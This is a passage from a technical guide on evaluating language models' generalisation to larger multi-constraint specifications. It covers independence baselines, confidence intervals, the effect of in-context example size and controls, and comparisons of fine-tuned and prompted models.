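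A translation can also be wrong even when every part is right. In one test by Andresel and colleagues, LTLGuard translated three requirements correctly but joined them with "or" instead of "and". An invented extra constraint also changes the meaning while leaving per-constraint accuracy at 100%. The tester should count both as joint failures.

When the task is to produce a circuit, per-constraint accuracy can make a useless answer look good. An arbiter circuit that never grants anything satisfies only the exclusion constraints, so its joint accuracy is always 0%, but its per-constraint accuracy is 33% with two clients, 50% with three and 82% with ten.

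### The independence baseline

Joint accuracy nearly always falls as specifications grow, so the tester needs to know how large a fall to expect from a model that handles each constraint as well as before. Suppose the model gets each constraint right with probability p, and a mistake on one does not change the chance of a mistake on another. It then gets all k constraints right with probability pᵏ, which is called the independence baseline.

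With p = 0.95, the baseline is 86% at size 3 and 74% at size 6. A model trained on at most three constraints that matches both scores has not failed to generalise. Its error rate per constraint is the same at both sizes, and its score falls because size 6 has twice as many constraints.

If the model instead scores 50% at size 6, solving p⁶ = 0.5 gives p ≈ 0.89. Its error rate per constraint has more than doubled, from 5% to 11%, which needs explaining. Correlated mistakes cannot be the whole explanation. If each of the six constraints failed 5% of the time, the chance of at least one failure would be at most 6 × 5% = 30%, however the failures were related. Joint accuracy would then be at least 70%, so a score of 50% means that per-constraint accuracy has fallen.

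However, if mistakes cluster in a few specifications, joint accuracy can stay at 74% while per-constraint accuracy drops well below 95%, hiding the decline. The tester should therefore report both scores at every size. Comparing per-constraint accuracy at small and large sizes shows whether constraints become harder to satisfy when there are more of them. To check whether mistakes cluster, the tester should also compare joint accuracy with pᵏ, where p is the per-constraint accuracy measured at size k.

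Harada and colleagues gave models writing tasks with one to ten compatible instructions, such as including a keyword or avoiding capital letters. They used two methods to predict how often models would follow all ten. Multiplying the success rates for each instruction given alone missed the observed result by 34 percentage points on average, while multiplying the success rates for each instruction in ten-instruction prompts missed by only 2. So the mistakes were close to independent, but the instructions were harder to follow together. In a companion programming test, Gemini 1.5 Pro kept to a maximum line length 99% of the time when that was the only style instruction and 20% of the time when there were five others.

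They also fitted a logistic regression (a standard S-shaped curve) to the results at smaller sizes and extended it to size 10, using the number of instructions as the only input. The prediction was off by 15 points when the curve was fitted to sizes up to 5, and by 3 points when it was fitted to sizes up to 9. The 15-point error is about as large as the effects that a held-out-size test is usually meant to detect.

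Each model needs its own baseline. *SWE-IF* (2025), a study of coding tasks, reports that most advanced models follow all their instructions less than half the time when there are three or more, and attributes this to the success rates for individual instructions multiplying together. With three instructions, multiplication alone brings a model below 50% only if it follows single instructions less than about 79% of the time. A model that follows single instructions 90% of the time should still follow all three 73% of the time.

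Different types of constraint need separate rates too. Suppose a model gets 99% of the arbiter's responses right and 93% of its exclusions. The two-client arbiter has two responses and one exclusion, so the average is 97%. Applying that average to the ten constraints of the four-client arbiter gives a baseline of 0.97¹⁰, or 74%. But four of those constraints are responses and six are exclusions, so the correct baseline is 0.99⁴ × 0.93⁶, or 62%. A tester who used the average would mistake the 12-point difference for a failure to generalise.

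### Constraint Saturation Evaluation

Vasileva measured the decline in detail with a benchmark called Constraint Saturation Evaluation, published in August 2026. In each test, a model writes a short text that must meet between 1 and 12 constraints at once, drawn from 36 types. These range from easy ones, such as avoiding a particular word, to hard ones, such as writing an exact number of characters. Vasileva tested 15 models, and programs carried out all 369,753 checks. The results below exclude the checks, about 15% of the total, on prompts that Vasileva had deliberately made impossible to satisfy.

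Averaged over the models, per-constraint accuracy at size k followed the formula 72.0% × 0.922ᵏ⁻¹, so each added constraint reduced it to about 92% of its previous value. Vasileva fitted the formula to sizes 1 to 8, and it predicted accuracy at sizes 9 to 12 with an average error of 0.2 percentage points. Joint accuracy fell much faster, from 70.7% at size 1 to 5.7% at size 8 and 1.4% at size 12. At size 8, the models met 41% of the individual constraints.

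Vasileva also measured how often pairs of constraints failed together. The average was 0.067 on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means two constraints always fail together. The strongest links were between constraints that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, a response with the wrong number of sentences fails every constraint that fixes the number of sentences.

The program that assembled the prompts discarded sets of constraints that conflicted, which made up about 32% of the candidate sets with 4 constraints and 98% of those with 12. The larger sets that remained are therefore highly selected, although Vasileva found no significant difference between set sizes in how hard the constraints were when given alone.

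If the failures are nearly independent, joint accuracy at size 8 should be close to 0.41⁸, or about 0.08%. The observed figure is roughly 70 times higher. Part of the gap comes from averaging over strong and weak models before taking the power. For example, if one model has a per-constraint accuracy of 80% and another has 20%, their average is 50%, which predicts a joint accuracy of 0.5⁸, or 0.4%. But the first model should get all eight constraints right 17% of the time and the second almost never, so the pair's true average is about 8%.

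The 15 models in the benchmark had accuracies from 12.1% to 80.2% at size 8. Raising each model's accuracy to the eighth power and then averaging gives 1.5%, three quarters of which comes from OpenAI's GPT-5.5. That average is much closer to 5.7% but still well below it, so pooling explains only some of the gap.

Failures that affect a whole response probably explain much of the rest. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused to answer about half of the possible prompts that they failed, and a refusal breaks most of the constraints at once. DeepSeek V4 Pro often left out the tags marking its final answer, so the checkers scored its reasoning as well. Its per-constraint and joint accuracy over all sizes were both 22.4%, so it nearly always met all of the constraints or none. Vasileva's correlation figures can understate this clustering because they are medians over models, which hide extreme behaviour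 in a few.

Even a weak correlation between constraints can raise the expected joint accuracy several-fold when there are eight of them. Harada and colleagues tested a beta-binomial model, which lets p vary from one prompt to the next. With an average p of 0.41 and a correlation of 0.067, it gives a joint accuracy of 0.5% at size 8, six times the independence baseline.

Vasileva also compares the results with a baseline and finds that the models beat it by 26 points at size 1. This gap cannot be a real effect, because joint and per-constraint accuracy are the same when there is only one constraint. It probably arises because the baseline uses pass rates averaged over all sizes, which are much lower than the rates at size 1. Checking that the baseline matches the observed score at size 1 quickly catches such an error.

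GPT-5.5 on its own shows both effects. It met 98.4% of constraints at size 1, which gives a baseline joint accuracy of 91% at size 6 and 89% at size 7. Its actual joint accuracy was at least 50% at size 6 and below 50% at size 7, so constraints became harder to meet when combined. Its per-constraint accuracy at size 6 was 85.8%, which would give a joint accuracy of only 40% (0.858⁶) if mistakes were independent, so its mistakes also clustered.

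The limit on output length also affected the ranking. Claude 4.7 Opus rose from tenth place to second when Vasileva raised its limit from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens. The limit should be high enough for the longest correct answer and any reasoning before it.

Vasileva prompted existing models and trained none under a size cap, so this decline, like o3's in LEXICON, could occur in a model that had seen every size in training.

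### Intervals, paired tests and sample size

A score from a limited number of specifications is an estimate. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the test questions as a random sample from a larger population. For a joint accuracy of J on n independent specifications, the standard error is √(J(1 − J)/n), and the 95% confidence interval is J ± 1.96 standard errors. The arbiter split described earlier has 38 test specifications of size 6. A score of 74% on them has an interval from 60% to 88%, which is too wide for most purposes.

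This formula fails for very small samples. If a model gets all seven specifications of size 12 right, the formula gives a standard error of zero. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, runs from 65% to 100%.

The baseline is also uncertain, and raising p to a power widens its interval. Suppose the tester estimates p = 0.95 from 100 specifications of size 3, or 300 constraints. The interval for p is about 0.925 to 0.975, so the baseline at size 6 could be from 63% to 86%. With 1,000 specifications, the range narrows to between 70% and 77%. Small specifications take little work to generate and mark, so it makes sense to test many of them.

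To choose a sample size, the tester decides on the smallest difference worth detecting. For two separate groups of n specifications, with true accuracies p₁ and p₂, the usual approximation is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Telling 74% from 60% takes about 170 specifications in each condition, while telling 74% from 70% takes about 2,000. The software library *evalci* (2026) does this kind of calculation and can correct for multiple comparisons, which matters here because testing five models at three sizes gives 15 chances of a false alarm.

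The 170 specifications have to be different, because results from rewordings of one specification, or from the constraints within it, are not independent. Miller calls such groups clusters, and found that allowing for them made the standard error on one reading test three times larger. Repeated answers to the same specification are not independent either. When Vasileva gave models five attempts at each prompt, the improvement was only about two-fifths of what independent attempts would have produced, because the models tended to repeat their failures. Averaging repeated answers still removes some noise. In one of Miller's examples, averaging two answers to each question cuts the variance of the score by a third, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

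When two models answer the same specifications, a paired test is more sensitive than an unpaired one. It uses the difference between the models on each specification, which removes the variation due to some specifications being harder than others. Suppose that on 170 specifications the ceiling model gets 126 right and the capped model gets 102. On 32 specifications only the ceiling model is right, and on 8 only the capped model is. The difference is 14 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.0 points without pairing and 3.6 points with it. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) generally recommends pairing because it adds precision without requiring more data.

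The tester can also use the small specification drawn from each large one as its paired control. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a common mistake in planning paired tests, which is to take the sample size from a standard calculator and reduce it to allow for the correlation between the models. With three of the five tools it examined, this gives half the number of questions needed, because those tools account for the variance of only one model.

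None of these intervals accounts for the randomness of training. Two copies of a model fine-tuned on the same data in a different order can score differently on the same test. Suppose five such copies score 74%, 70%, 61%, 78% and 52% at size 6. The mean is 67%, and the 95% interval for the average over training runs extends about 13 points either side. To narrow it, the tester would have to train more copies. Adding more test specifications would hardly help, because most of the variation is between copies.

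## How examples in the prompt change the result

A tester can put a few solved specifications in the prompt before the one the model has to handle. If the tester changes only the size of these examples, and not the model or the test specifications, a consistent change in the score must come from the examples. In one experiment described below, a single large example raised the score from 0 to 13 out of 24.

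### What a target-size example supplies

Suppose a model's fine-tuning examples have at most three constraints, and the test is the three-client arbiter, which has six. The prompt could contain solved specifications with three constraints, or a solved specification other than the arbiter with six.

A size-6 example shows the model how long its answer should be. The example's solution has six formulas, either on separate lines or joined by five ∧ signs, and the model can match that layout. The example also shows when to stop, which was one of the difficulties Lake and Baroni's networks had with long commands.

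Examples also show how to join the constraints. If every example has only one constraint, the prompt doesn't show whether the tester wants one conjunction or a list of separate formulas, because the answers look the same either way. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) measures the effect of a similar ambiguity in a simpler task, where the model sees pairs such as a country and a sport and has to complete a new pair. The researchers changed only the pool that the examples came from, keeping the test items, the template and the number of examples the same. Examples that fitted a single rule gave higher accuracy than ambiguous ones, and the difference generally grew with the number of examples. For specifications, two constraints per example are enough to remove the ambiguity, so even small examples should have at least two.

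Larger examples also contain more text to copy. The five-client arbiter family has only 15 constraints, so two random examples with six constraints each include, on average, 3.8 of the six constraints in a test specification. Two random examples with three constraints each include, on average, only 2.2 of those six.

Models trained with examples in the prompt can come to rely on copying them. In *Diverse Demonstrations Improve In-context Compositional Generalization*, Levy, Bogin and Berant (2022) fine-tuned T5, an older language model, to turn questions about US geography into formal queries. When each prompt included the three example queries that most closely matched the question, in both training and testing, T5 got 20.8% right on queries longer than those in training, compared with 37.2% without examples. On a random split the scores were almost equal, at 90.7% and 92.5%. Levy and colleagues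 call this problem over-copying. They argue that a close match contains most of the answer during training, so the model learns to copy large pieces and gets little practice at combining small ones.

If the prompt contains an example of the target size, the test measures whether the model can handle a size it has just seen. It no longer measures extrapolation in size, even if the model's fine-tuning data stopped at size 3. A developer may still want the result if one large solved specification will always be available, but the tester should report it separately from extrapolation results.

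Using only small examples in the prompt doesn't guarantee that the target size is new to the model. *COGITAO* (2025) describes a visual reasoning test in which leading language models got five examples with one or two objects and then a problem with three or four. The test controls the sizes in the prompt but not those in the models' training data, which is secret.

### Changing only the size of the examples

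The cleanest experiment on example size uses coloured grids. *BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, August 2026) describes a 150-million-parameter model for grid puzzles. It is not a language model. It receives a few grids with their transformed versions, works out the transformation and applies it to a new grid. The examples change the model's internal memory but not its weights, so this is a form of in-context learning.

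After freezing the model, the researchers generated new puzzles, each with three solved examples and two test grids. In one task, the model had to put coloured bars in order of length. In another, it had to recolour only the cells inside every one of several nested frames. The examples had two to four bars or one to three levels of nesting, and the test grids went beyond those ranges. With two attempts allowed, the model was nearly perfect on up to five bars, then got 29 of 36 outputs right with six, 8 of 24 with seven and 1 of 24 with eight. On nesting, it was nearly perfect up to depth four and got 29 of 36 right at depth five. In two other tasks, extending a line and copying a shape, accuracy did not decline over the sizes tested.

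The researchers then gave the model the same 24 test inputs, byte for byte, for each of the two harder tasks under two sets of examples. One set stopped at size three or four, and the other included one example at the target size.

| Task | Attempts allowed | Small examples only | With one target-size example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering eight bars | 1 | 0/24 | 12/24 |
| Ordering eight bars | 2 | 0/24 | 13/24 |
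| Nesting at depth five | 1 | 15/24 | 16/24 |
| Nesting at depth five | 2 | 19/24 | 24/24 |

Engdahl and colleagues use these results to separate two causes of failure. A model that can carry out a task at the target size may still fail to extrapolate to that size from small examples. Adding a target-size example to the prompt should fix this. If the model still fails, the likely problem is execution. Engdahl and colleagues conclude that the nesting failures were mostly failures to extrapolate, while ordering also had an execution problem, since 11 of the 24 outputs were still wrong. The ceiling model described earlier is used to make a similar distinction, but by changing the training data instead of the prompt.

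The evidence that the target-size example helps with nesting is weaker than the perfect score suggests. With one attempt, the example added only one correct output, so most of its benefit came from the model's second attempt. With two attempts, five outputs changed from wrong to right and none changed from right to wrong. If the example had no effect, five changes would all go in the same direction about 6% of the time. The gain on ordering is far too large to be due to chance. The paper also describes the target-size example as an addition, so those prompts may have contained one more example than the others. If so, adding another small example might have helped too.

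In the earlier run with eight bars, only 3 of 24 outputs had the right dimensions. At nesting depth five, all 36 did, and wrong answers usually contained a single mistake about what was inside what. The target-size example may therefore have helped with ordering largely by showing how big the answer should be.

Bertolazzi, Vargas Guzmán and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison with language models in *Teaching Small Language Models to Learn Logic through Meta-Learning*. They fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen 2.5 on prompts that each contained three solved examples, a new statement and a list of premises such as "All wugs are blumps". The model had to pick out exactly the premises needed to prove the new statement. The length of a proof was the number of "All … are …" premises in it. For each type of proof, they left the five longest lengths out of training and tested only on those. The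 solved examples in the test prompts had either the shorter lengths used in training or the lengths being tested.

| Model size (parameters) | Trained and tested without examples | Short examples | Target-length examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 63.5% | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| 3 billion | 76.8% | 87.6% | 95.9% |
| 7 billion | 80.8% | 90.0% | 96.8% |

Replacing short examples with target-length ones removed about two thirds of the errors at every model size. Some of this improvement may come from copying, because the examples used the same list of premises as the test statement, and two long proofs from one list are likely to overlap. A bias towards short answers also remained. Even with target-length examples, 88% of the largest model's mistakes left out a necessary premise.

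Hosseini, Vani and colleagues (2022), in *On the Compositional Generalization Gap of In-Context Learning*, defined a measure that suits these comparisons:

relative gap = (accuracy with matching examples − accuracy with non-matching examples) / accuracy with matching examples

The examples came either from the same half of a split data set as the test item or from the other half, which differed in structure but not in size. Larger models tended to have smaller relative gaps. The results from Bertolazzi and colleagues follow the same pattern for length, with gaps of 17%, 9% and 7% from the smallest model to the largest. On the same measure, the grid-puzzle model's gap with two attempts was 21% for nesting and 100% for ordering.

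### When small examples get in the way

If no large example is available, a tester might add more small ones instead. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, found that this can make results worse. (This is a different team from the one behind Lang2LTL.)

The tasks used invented symbols so that the models had to learn them from the prompt. An asterisk before two words meant "replace each word with its opposite", and a hash sign after them meant "swap them", so the correct answer to "* Eager Proud #" was "Humble Listless". The experiment tested 12 open-weight models on nine composite tasks like this, each made of two simple ones. Each prompt contained 2 to 30 examples of each simple task and 0 to 10 of the composite task.

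Accuracy on composite questions rose with more composite examples in the prompt but usually fell with more simple ones. For Llama-13B, average accuracy dropped by 7.5% as the number of examples of each simple task rose from 2 to 30. Some larger models barely changed on the easier tasks, where they were already close to perfect, but they also got worse on harder ones, such as opposites followed by a swap.

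The wrong answers show why, because as the prompt gained examples of one simple task, the models more often did only that task and ignored the other half of the question. They seemed to imitate each kind of example roughly in proportion to how common it was. Two composite examples are a third of the total when the prompt has two examples of each simple task, but only 2 in 62 when it has 30 of each.

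The models matched questions to examples mainly by their symbols. Adding simple examples had little effect when Liu and colleagues gave the composite task different symbols, but it still changed the results when they kept the symbols and replaced the words with material from an unrelated task.

Labelling each example as simple or composite raised the average accuracy of all nine models tested this way, by between 0.1 and 11.4 percentage points, but extra simple examples still hurt performance. A more detailed format, which worked better, writes every example as a full sequence of steps, with question marks for the steps that a simple example lacks, to show where each skill belongs. With 30 examples of each simple task and two composite ones, this format outperformed the plain prompt for 11 of the 12 models. Showing the intermediate step only in the composite examples helped seven of the 12.

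The paper also analyses in theory how many examples are enough to learn a composite task. Suppose the task consists of T steps, each taken from a set H of possible functions, and the learner should succeed with probability 1 − δ. If the learner sees only composite examples and ignores the steps, a number of examples proportional to T ln|H| + ln(1/δ) is enough. If it knows which examples belong to which step, and the composite examples show their intermediate results, a number proportional to ln|H| + ln(T/δ) is enough. With 100 possible functions and δ = 0.05, going from two steps to ten raises the first expression from 12 to 49 and the second only from 8.3 to 9.9. The paper also proves that a learner that cannot tell the kinds of example apart will do badly on some tasks. These results concern what an ideal learning rule could achieve, and language models may not learn from prompts in that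 way.

Unlike steps applied in sequence, constraints joined by "and" can be translated separately, so an example with one constraint correctly demonstrates part of the task. Small examples may therefore do less harm in specification tasks. A model that imitates them might still translate one constraint out of six and stop. The tester can check for this by counting the constraints in each wrong answer. If the counts cluster around the number in the examples, the model is probably imitating them. Liu and colleagues did not test the strongest models, so the size of the effect in current ones is unknown.

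Training can teach a model to use small examples well. Lee, Lampinen and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning*, trained small Transformers from scratch on sequences of arithmetic problems. Each sequence contained examples of aˣ, then of bˣ, then of b raised to the power aˣ, mostly using remainders after division by 59. When tested on pairs of a and b that had never appeared together in training, the models could often solve the combined problem before seeing any combined example for that pair.

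Lee and colleagues also checked whether the models used the simple examples, by showing examples for one pair and asking about another. Models trained with up to eight combined examples per sequence failed, as expected if they were building the answer from the simple examples. Models trained with 16 improved slightly as they saw combined examples for the new pair, so they had also learned to work from these directly. The models that Liu's team tested had no special training in combining examples this way, which may explain why simple examples hurt them.

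### Choosing examples by similarity, variety and structure

Early research on this subject mostly examined which examples to choose, not how large they should be. Levy and colleagues gave Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, 24 examples at a time and tested it on geography queries longer than any of them. Random examples gave 30.7% accuracy and the most similar ones gave 64.3%. A third method, which reached 72.7%, used a smaller model to predict the query, broke the prediction into fragments, and looked for examples that contained those fragments, starting with the largest fragments. The choice of examples therefore changed accuracy by up to 42 percentage points. If a tester picks small examples at random and large ones by similarity, the selection method could easily affect accuracy more than the size of the examples does.

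An, Lin and colleagues (2023) concluded in *How Do In-Context Examples Affect Compositional Generalization?* that good examples are similar in structure to the test item, different from each other and individually simple. *Compositional Exemplars for In-context Learning* (2023) also selects examples as a set, so that one covers what another lacks, and reports better results on longer programs.

In *Investigating the (De)Composition Capabilities of Large Language Models…*, Xu and Wang (2025) measured how much it helps when examples in the prompt have a similar structure to the answer. They invented a formal language with ten functions for questions about tables, and wrote 323 questions that each needed four function calls. The prompt contained three examples that together used every function in the answer. A question had a compositional gap if none of its examples connected the functions in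 the same pattern as the answer. They varied the examples so that either every question had a gap or none did. They then repeated the test with an extra, very simple example of each function in the prompt.

| Model | No gaps | All gaps | No gaps, functions also shown singly | All gaps, functions also shown singly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.7% | 79.3% | 96.6% | 93.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.4% | 89.8% | 99.4% | 98.1% |
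| DeepSeek-2.5 | 76.2% | 63.5% | 93.2% | 84.5% |
| Mistral Large | 83.3% | 76.5% | 98.5% | 96.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 83.6% | 71.8% | 94.7% | 87.6% |

Scores were 4.7 to 12.7 points lower without the matching pattern in the prompt, or 1.2 to 8.7 points lower when the prompt also showed each function on its own. These simple examples raised every score, unlike those in Liu's experiments. This may be because the examples here showed the models what unfamiliar functions did, and each prompt had only one example per function.

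All the questions were the same size, so the table shows an effect of structure alone. A target-size example can help through both its size and its structure, since a specification with six constraints is more likely to resemble another with six than one with three. To separate the two effects, the tester can choose target-size examples whose mix of constraints differs from that of the test specification. If the test specification has three exclusions and three responses, for instance, an example could have five exclusions and one response.

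The models in the table date from 2024, and stronger ones may lose less. Names mattered even more than structure for these models. When Xu and Wang gave each function a name that suited a different function, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 81.4% to 44.3%. Signal names should therefore follow the same convention in all the examples.

Similar examples can also reduce accuracy. In *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026), replacing random examples with similar ones retrieved from the training data cut accuracy from 68.1% to 26.5%. This drop is not typical, because the researchers chose settings where examples already did worse than step-by-step reasoning. They attribute it to the retrieved examples being much longer and to the models sometimes solving a problem from an example instead of the assigned one. Large specifications make long examples, so both problems could also affect a target-size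 example.

### Controls

The tester isolates the effect of example size by running the same test specifications with several prompts and comparing the answers in pairs. The table below gives a design for a target size of 6, using the arbiter family. The examples come from the size-6 specifications set aside for the ceiling model, so none of them are in the test.

| Prompt | Examples | Constraints in total | What a comparison with the first prompt tests |
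|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Two of size 6 | 12 | |
| Split | The same two, each cut into two of size 3 | 12 | Whether grouping the constraints matters when the content is the same |
| Equal number | Two of size 3 | 6 | Whether larger examples help when their number is the same |
| Equal tokens | Two of size 3, with long signal names and wordy English | 6 | Whether longer text alone explains the difference |
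| Irrelevant | Two of size 6 about an unrelated system | 12 | Whether length and layout are enough |
| None | None | 0 | Whether the examples help at all |

A single comparison isn't enough to show whether large examples in the prompt work better than small ones. If the prompts have equal numbers of examples, the large ones contain twice as many constraints, so the model has more fragments to copy. Splitting each large example into two small ones keeps every constraint word for word, but turns two examples into four. If the large examples beat both alternatives, neither the number of examples nor their total content can easily explain the result.

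The equal-tokens prompt matters because prompt length itself affects the result. *The ROI of Small Examples* (2026) compares short and long examples under a fixed token budget, mostly on question answering, and finds that many short examples usually work better than a few long ones. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* reduced the number of retrieved examples until the total length matched that of the ordinary prompt. The tester can likewise match the lengths of the two prompts here by adding more size-3 examples instead of padding the text.

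The irrelevant prompt could use examples that describe a lift, with correct translations but different signals and constraint types. These examples still show six formulas in the right layout, but contain nothing useful to copy. If they help as much as the arbiter examples, the model mainly needed to see what a long answer looks like. If they don't help, the unfamiliar subject may have distracted the model and cancelled out the benefit of seeing longer answers. Adding a prompt with irrelevant examples of size 3 would test this, because they have the same distraction without the larger size.

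The examples also need shuffling. The accuracy of two models changed drastically depending on whether Liu and colleagues placed the composite examples first, in the middle or last, so in the main experiments they shuffled every prompt four ways and averaged the results. If a prompt mixes sizes, the large example should not always come last, next to the test specification, because the tester could then mistake an effect of position for an effect of size.

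The program that selects the examples can also leak information. In *Compositional Exemplars for In-context Learning*, the language model saw no examples of the held-out combinations, but the researchers had trained the selection program on data that included them. A selector trained on specifications of size 6 might pick small examples that fit together into the right answer. The tester should apply the size cap to the selector's training data too, and should not let the selector see the reference formula for the test specification.

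## Comparing models that have seen different things

Researchers often compare a small model fine-tuned for a task with a large general model given a few solved examples in its prompt. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (Aruta, Improta and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for a logic that describes what groups of agents can bring about over time. The best fine-tuned model, which had at most 7 billion parameters, reached 84% accuracy, and the best prompted model, which was proprietary, reached 86%.

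In a held-out-size test, this kind of comparison can favour either model, depending on the examples in the large model's prompt. Suppose the small model was trained on specifications with up to five constraints, and the test specifications have ten. If the prompt examples also have ten, only the large model has seen the target size. If the examples are much smaller, or there are none, the large model may fail because it hasn't been shown which symbols to use or how to join the constraints. The tester therefore has to decide what the comparison is for and set the conditions accordingly.

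### Equal information, best use or equal cost

Comparing methods on equal information means testing which one learns more from the same examples. Early comparisons of fine-tuning with prompting often didn't test this fairly because the prompted models were hundreds of times larger. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) used a single family of models, with 125 million to 30 billion parameters, and gave each method 16 examples. The models had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and the test was designed to expose models that rely on words the two sentences share. The prompted 30-billion-parameter model beat the fine-tuned 125-million-parameter model by 11 percentage points. When both models had 13 billion parameters, fine-tuning won by 11 points.

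It is hard to give prompting and fine-tuning the same information when there are many examples. In their work on artificial grammars, Ghosh and colleagues gave both methods the same strings and used the best settings for each. They could fine-tune on 1,024 strings, but some of their 18 models could not fit that many in a prompt, so they limited the main comparison of prompting to 32 to include every model. Fine-tuning brought every model close to a perfect score, but prompting results varied widely between model families, so a single model's results are a poor guide to prompting in general.

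The tester's choice of settings can also give a model information. *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (Anil, Wu and colleagues, 2022) found that copies of a model fine-tuned with different learning rates and batch sizes could perform equally well at the trained lengths and very differently at longer ones. Mosbach and colleagues found that 50 examples from the harder test were enough to pick out the training checkpoints that did well on it. A tester who chooses a checkpoint or the wording of a prompt by its score at size 10 has used information from the target size, even if the training data stops at size 5. Testers should make both choices using only specifications no larger than K.

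A developer deciding what to deploy needs a different comparison, in which each model gets the set-up a competent user would choose. One model may have large examples and a solver, while the other has thousands of small training specifications. This is a fair way to choose between two systems, but it doesn't show which part of the set-up caused the difference in results. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review, lists entangled modelling choices and unequal training data among the factors that confound comparisons.

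A comparison can instead be limited to models that run on similar computing resources. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) wanted translators that could run on a robot, so in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* they compared their own with other models that run locally. They measured accuracy, running time and energy on a laptop and a Raspberry Pi. Their translator picks answers from fixed options instead of writing text. On one benchmark, it made 3.6 times fewer errors than the best fine-tuned language model and used about a tenth of the running time and energy.

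However, the translator's design can limit the size of the formulas it produces. One version builds a formula from the top of its syntax tree downwards, to a maximum depth chosen in advance. Joining ten constraints in a chain takes nine levels of "and", while a balanced tree needs only four. If the maximum is too low, the translator will fail on large specifications regardless of what it has learned.

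Fine-tuning a small model costs more at the start than prompting a large one, but less with each use. If fine-tuning costs F, and each specification costs s with the small model and l with the large one, the small model becomes cheaper overall after F/(l − s) specifications. With invented prices of $190 for fine-tuning, 0.1 cents per specification for the small model and 2 cents for the large one, that happens after 10,000 specifications. Adding target-size examples to the prompt raises l because the developer pays for the longer prompt every time.

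### A grid of conditions

Testing every model with no examples, with small examples and with target-size examples avoids relying on one arbitrary pairing. The results below are invented joint accuracy figures for a translation task, where K is 5 and every test specification has ten constraints.

| Model | No examples | Two examples of size 5 | Two examples of size 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, fine-tuned on sizes 1–5 | 62% | 64% | 66% |
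| Same small model, not fine-tuned | 0% | 6% | 15% |
| Large general model | 8% | 49% | 81% |
| Small model, fine-tuned on sizes 1–10 (ceiling) | 70% | | |

With no examples, the fine-tuned model scores 62% and the large one 8%. This supports the claim that the fine-tuned model can be used without examples and the large one can't. It is little evidence about the effect of specification size until the tester also tries the large model on specifications with one or two constraints. If the large model fails on those too, it probably hasn't learned the format.

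With examples of size 5, neither model's fine-tuning data or prompt contains a larger specification, so this column is the right one for claims about going beyond K. Here the fine-tuned model scores 64% and the large model 49%. With examples of size 10, the large model scores 81% and the fine-tuned model 66%. The large model is therefore the better choice for a developer who has two solved specifications of that size, but this result is not evidence that it can extrapolate.

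The usual comparison is between the fine-tuned model's score without examples, 62%, and the large model's score with examples. The large model scores 13 points lower or 19 points higher, depending only on the size of the examples. The effect was even greater on the ordering task in the grid-puzzle experiment by Engdahl and colleagues.

A higher score at size 10 also doesn't mean a model generalises better. Suppose, with the same size-5 examples in the prompt, the fine-tuned model gets 80% of size-5 specifications right and the large model gets 70%. If mistakes are independent, doubling the number of constraints squares these scores, giving baselines of 64% and 49% at size 10. If both models match these baselines, the fine-tuned model is better at handling constraints, but neither model gets worse at it as the number of constraints rises.

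The untuned row shows that fine-tuning raises the small model's score from 6% to 64%, so most of its ability on this task comes from the training. The ceiling row reaches only 70%, so in this example adding large specifications to the training data would gain at most 8 points, and the small model would still score below the large model's best.

Size-10 examples add only two points to the fine-tuned model's score, compared with 32 for the large model. One possible reason is that fine-tuning has weakened the smaller gainer's ability to use examples. Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in *Contrast Matters*, using four open-weight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, mainly on machine translation. When the prompt contained a close match to the test sentence, models fine-tuned without examples did worse than the original models, and models fine-tuned with random examples in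 each prompt did worse still. Models fine-tuned with the most similar examples could still use a close match, but they did worse when there wasn't one and were more inclined to copy. Fine-tuning with a mixture of related and unrelated examples worked well whether or not the prompt contained a close match.

The tester can therefore train another copy of the small model on prompts that mix related and unrelated examples, all no larger than K. If target-size examples help this copy much more, the two-point gain reflects the training method and is weak evidence of how useful large examples are.

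### The same data in the prompt or in training

Lampinen and colleagues came close to comparing prompting and fine-tuning on equal information. Besides the experiment with celebrities described earlier, they invented comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" and asked for the reverse. Prompting again beat fine-tuning, but by less than in the celebrity experiment. It was clearly better on simple syllogisms, where the model had to draw a conclusion from two statements. On a larger collection of 2,200 documents about 110 categories, which used invented words throughout, prompting's advantage varied with the type of question. Questions about categories for which the data gave only one fact remained hard for both methods.

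These results come with several qualifications:

- For the largest data sets, the researchers put only a random eighth of the documents in the prompt, because longer prompts confused the model. The documents overlapped, so this removed less information than it might seem.
- The main results are for one model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. A smaller version did worse with prompting than with fine-tuning on some tests, including syllogisms.
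- When the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words, prompting became much less accurate. Invented signal names keep a test out of the pre-training data, but they may put the prompted model at a disadvantage.

Fine-tuning scored near zero on the celebrity test because the model, given several names to choose from, always chose ones that had been answers during training. A model fine-tuned on specifications with at most five constraints might similarly favour answers with five or fewer, so here too the tester should count the constraints in its wrong answers.

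Fine-tuning worked better, and often outperformed prompting, when the researchers had a model draw inferences from the training data and added those inferences to the data. The same method could break a cap on the size of training specifications, because a model asked to combine facts from several specifications may write one that exceeds the cap.

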